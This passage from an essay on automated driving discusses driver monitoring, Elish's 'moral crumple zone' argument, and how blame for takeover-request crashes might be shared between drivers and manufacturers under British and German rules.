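Monitoring the driver helps a car predict when a request will go unanswered. If it detects that the driver is asleep, it can try to wake them long before they need to take over, or begin looking for a place to stop without first waiting ten seconds for a reply. Monitoring works less well for a driver absorbed in a film, who may look alert without being ready to drive.

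GB 44721-2026 is a product safety standard, so it doesn't settle who is to blame after a crash, but the monitoring could affect who is blamed. A manufacturer would struggle to blame a driver for not responding if its car had recorded ten minutes earlier that the driver was unfit to respond. The monitoring records could also count against a driver who had ignored repeated warnings to stay awake.

### Elish and the moral crumple zone

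A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that human operators can play a similar part in automated systems. When a system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, even if that person had little real control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

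Elish develops the idea from two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open, but the operators believed it had closed because of a control room light that showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew, suddenly flying by hand at night over the Atlantic, stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on the operators' mistakes and paid too little attention to the design that had left them poorly placed to act.

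Her argument applies easily to takeover requests. A carmaker could design a system that hands over control whenever it is in difficulty, so that a person is formally the driver for the last two seconds before every crash but has no chance of preventing it.

Two accidents can't show how often this happens, and Elish's account of them is an interpretation. People near a machine can still be at fault. A driver who tapes over the monitoring camera and then sleeps through a request has done something wrong, however the prompt is designed.

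Defenders of the driver's duty can reply that it is fair if the request is clear, the driver has enough time to respond, and the car can keep itself safe when nobody does. The driver then has real control, including the option of doing nothing. People accept a similar duty for doctors on call, who may sleep but must wake up when the phone rings, and nobody thinks the hospital is merely using them to take the blame. The five aims in Section 7 are much the same as these conditions.

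The reply is reasonable, but only if its conditions hold for the particular person in the driver's seat. Ten seconds may be enough for most drivers but too little for some. Most drivers also never practise taking over, whereas a hospital trains its doctors for the emergencies it calls them to.

### A driver who answers wrongly after four seconds

Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h asks its driver to take over within ten seconds because of roadworks ahead. The request is clear, and the car could stop safely by itself. After four seconds, the driver takes the wheel, steers into the next lane without looking and hits an overtaking car.

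The reply to Elish seems to cover this case. The driver had six seconds left to check the mirror, as every competent driver knows to do before changing lanes, and could also have chosen to do nothing. It would therefore be odd to say that the driver had no control.

But the mistake was also predictable. In the Munich simulator, most people intervened in a manoeuvre that needed no help, and some steered into occupied lanes. A manufacturer that knew this could have designed the car, which had just detected the overtaking vehicle, to display a warning or resist the turn while leaving the brakes working. The driver's carelessness doesn't excuse the manufacturer from preventing a common error when it can. Both are at fault, and a fair division of blame would depend largely on what the car displayed during those four seconds.

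British law would probably focus on the driver, who lost the immunity by taking control. The driver could argue that a careful and competent person who had just looked up might have done the same, but that argument would be hard to win because the driver could have checked the mirror. A driver who had waited another six seconds would have remained protected, so the Act gives people a reason to use the time they have. The German duty to respond without delay could encourage them to take over sooner. Looking round first is surely not culpable hesitation, but a driver can't be certain of that because the law doesn't specify how many seconds are allowed.

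Suppose instead that the car detected the roadworks late and gave the driver only four seconds in total. The driver made the same mistake, but had no time to correct it and no safe alternative if the car could no longer stop. The defence of the duty fails here because its own conditions aren't met, and Elish's description fits. Holding the driver mainly responsible would also reduce the pressure on the manufacturer to detect roadworks earlier.

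The answer changes again if the car only asked the driver to choose between waiting and passing, and the driver tapped "pass" after four seconds. The car was still steering and had a better view of the lane behind than the driver. A tap by a passenger or a hurried driver may be a mistake, but the company decided that a tap was enough to send the car into an occupied lane. Under the British Act, the driver would probably still count as the user-in-charge, since choosing an option on a screen is hardly controlling the car, and the company would stay responsible for the manoeuvre.
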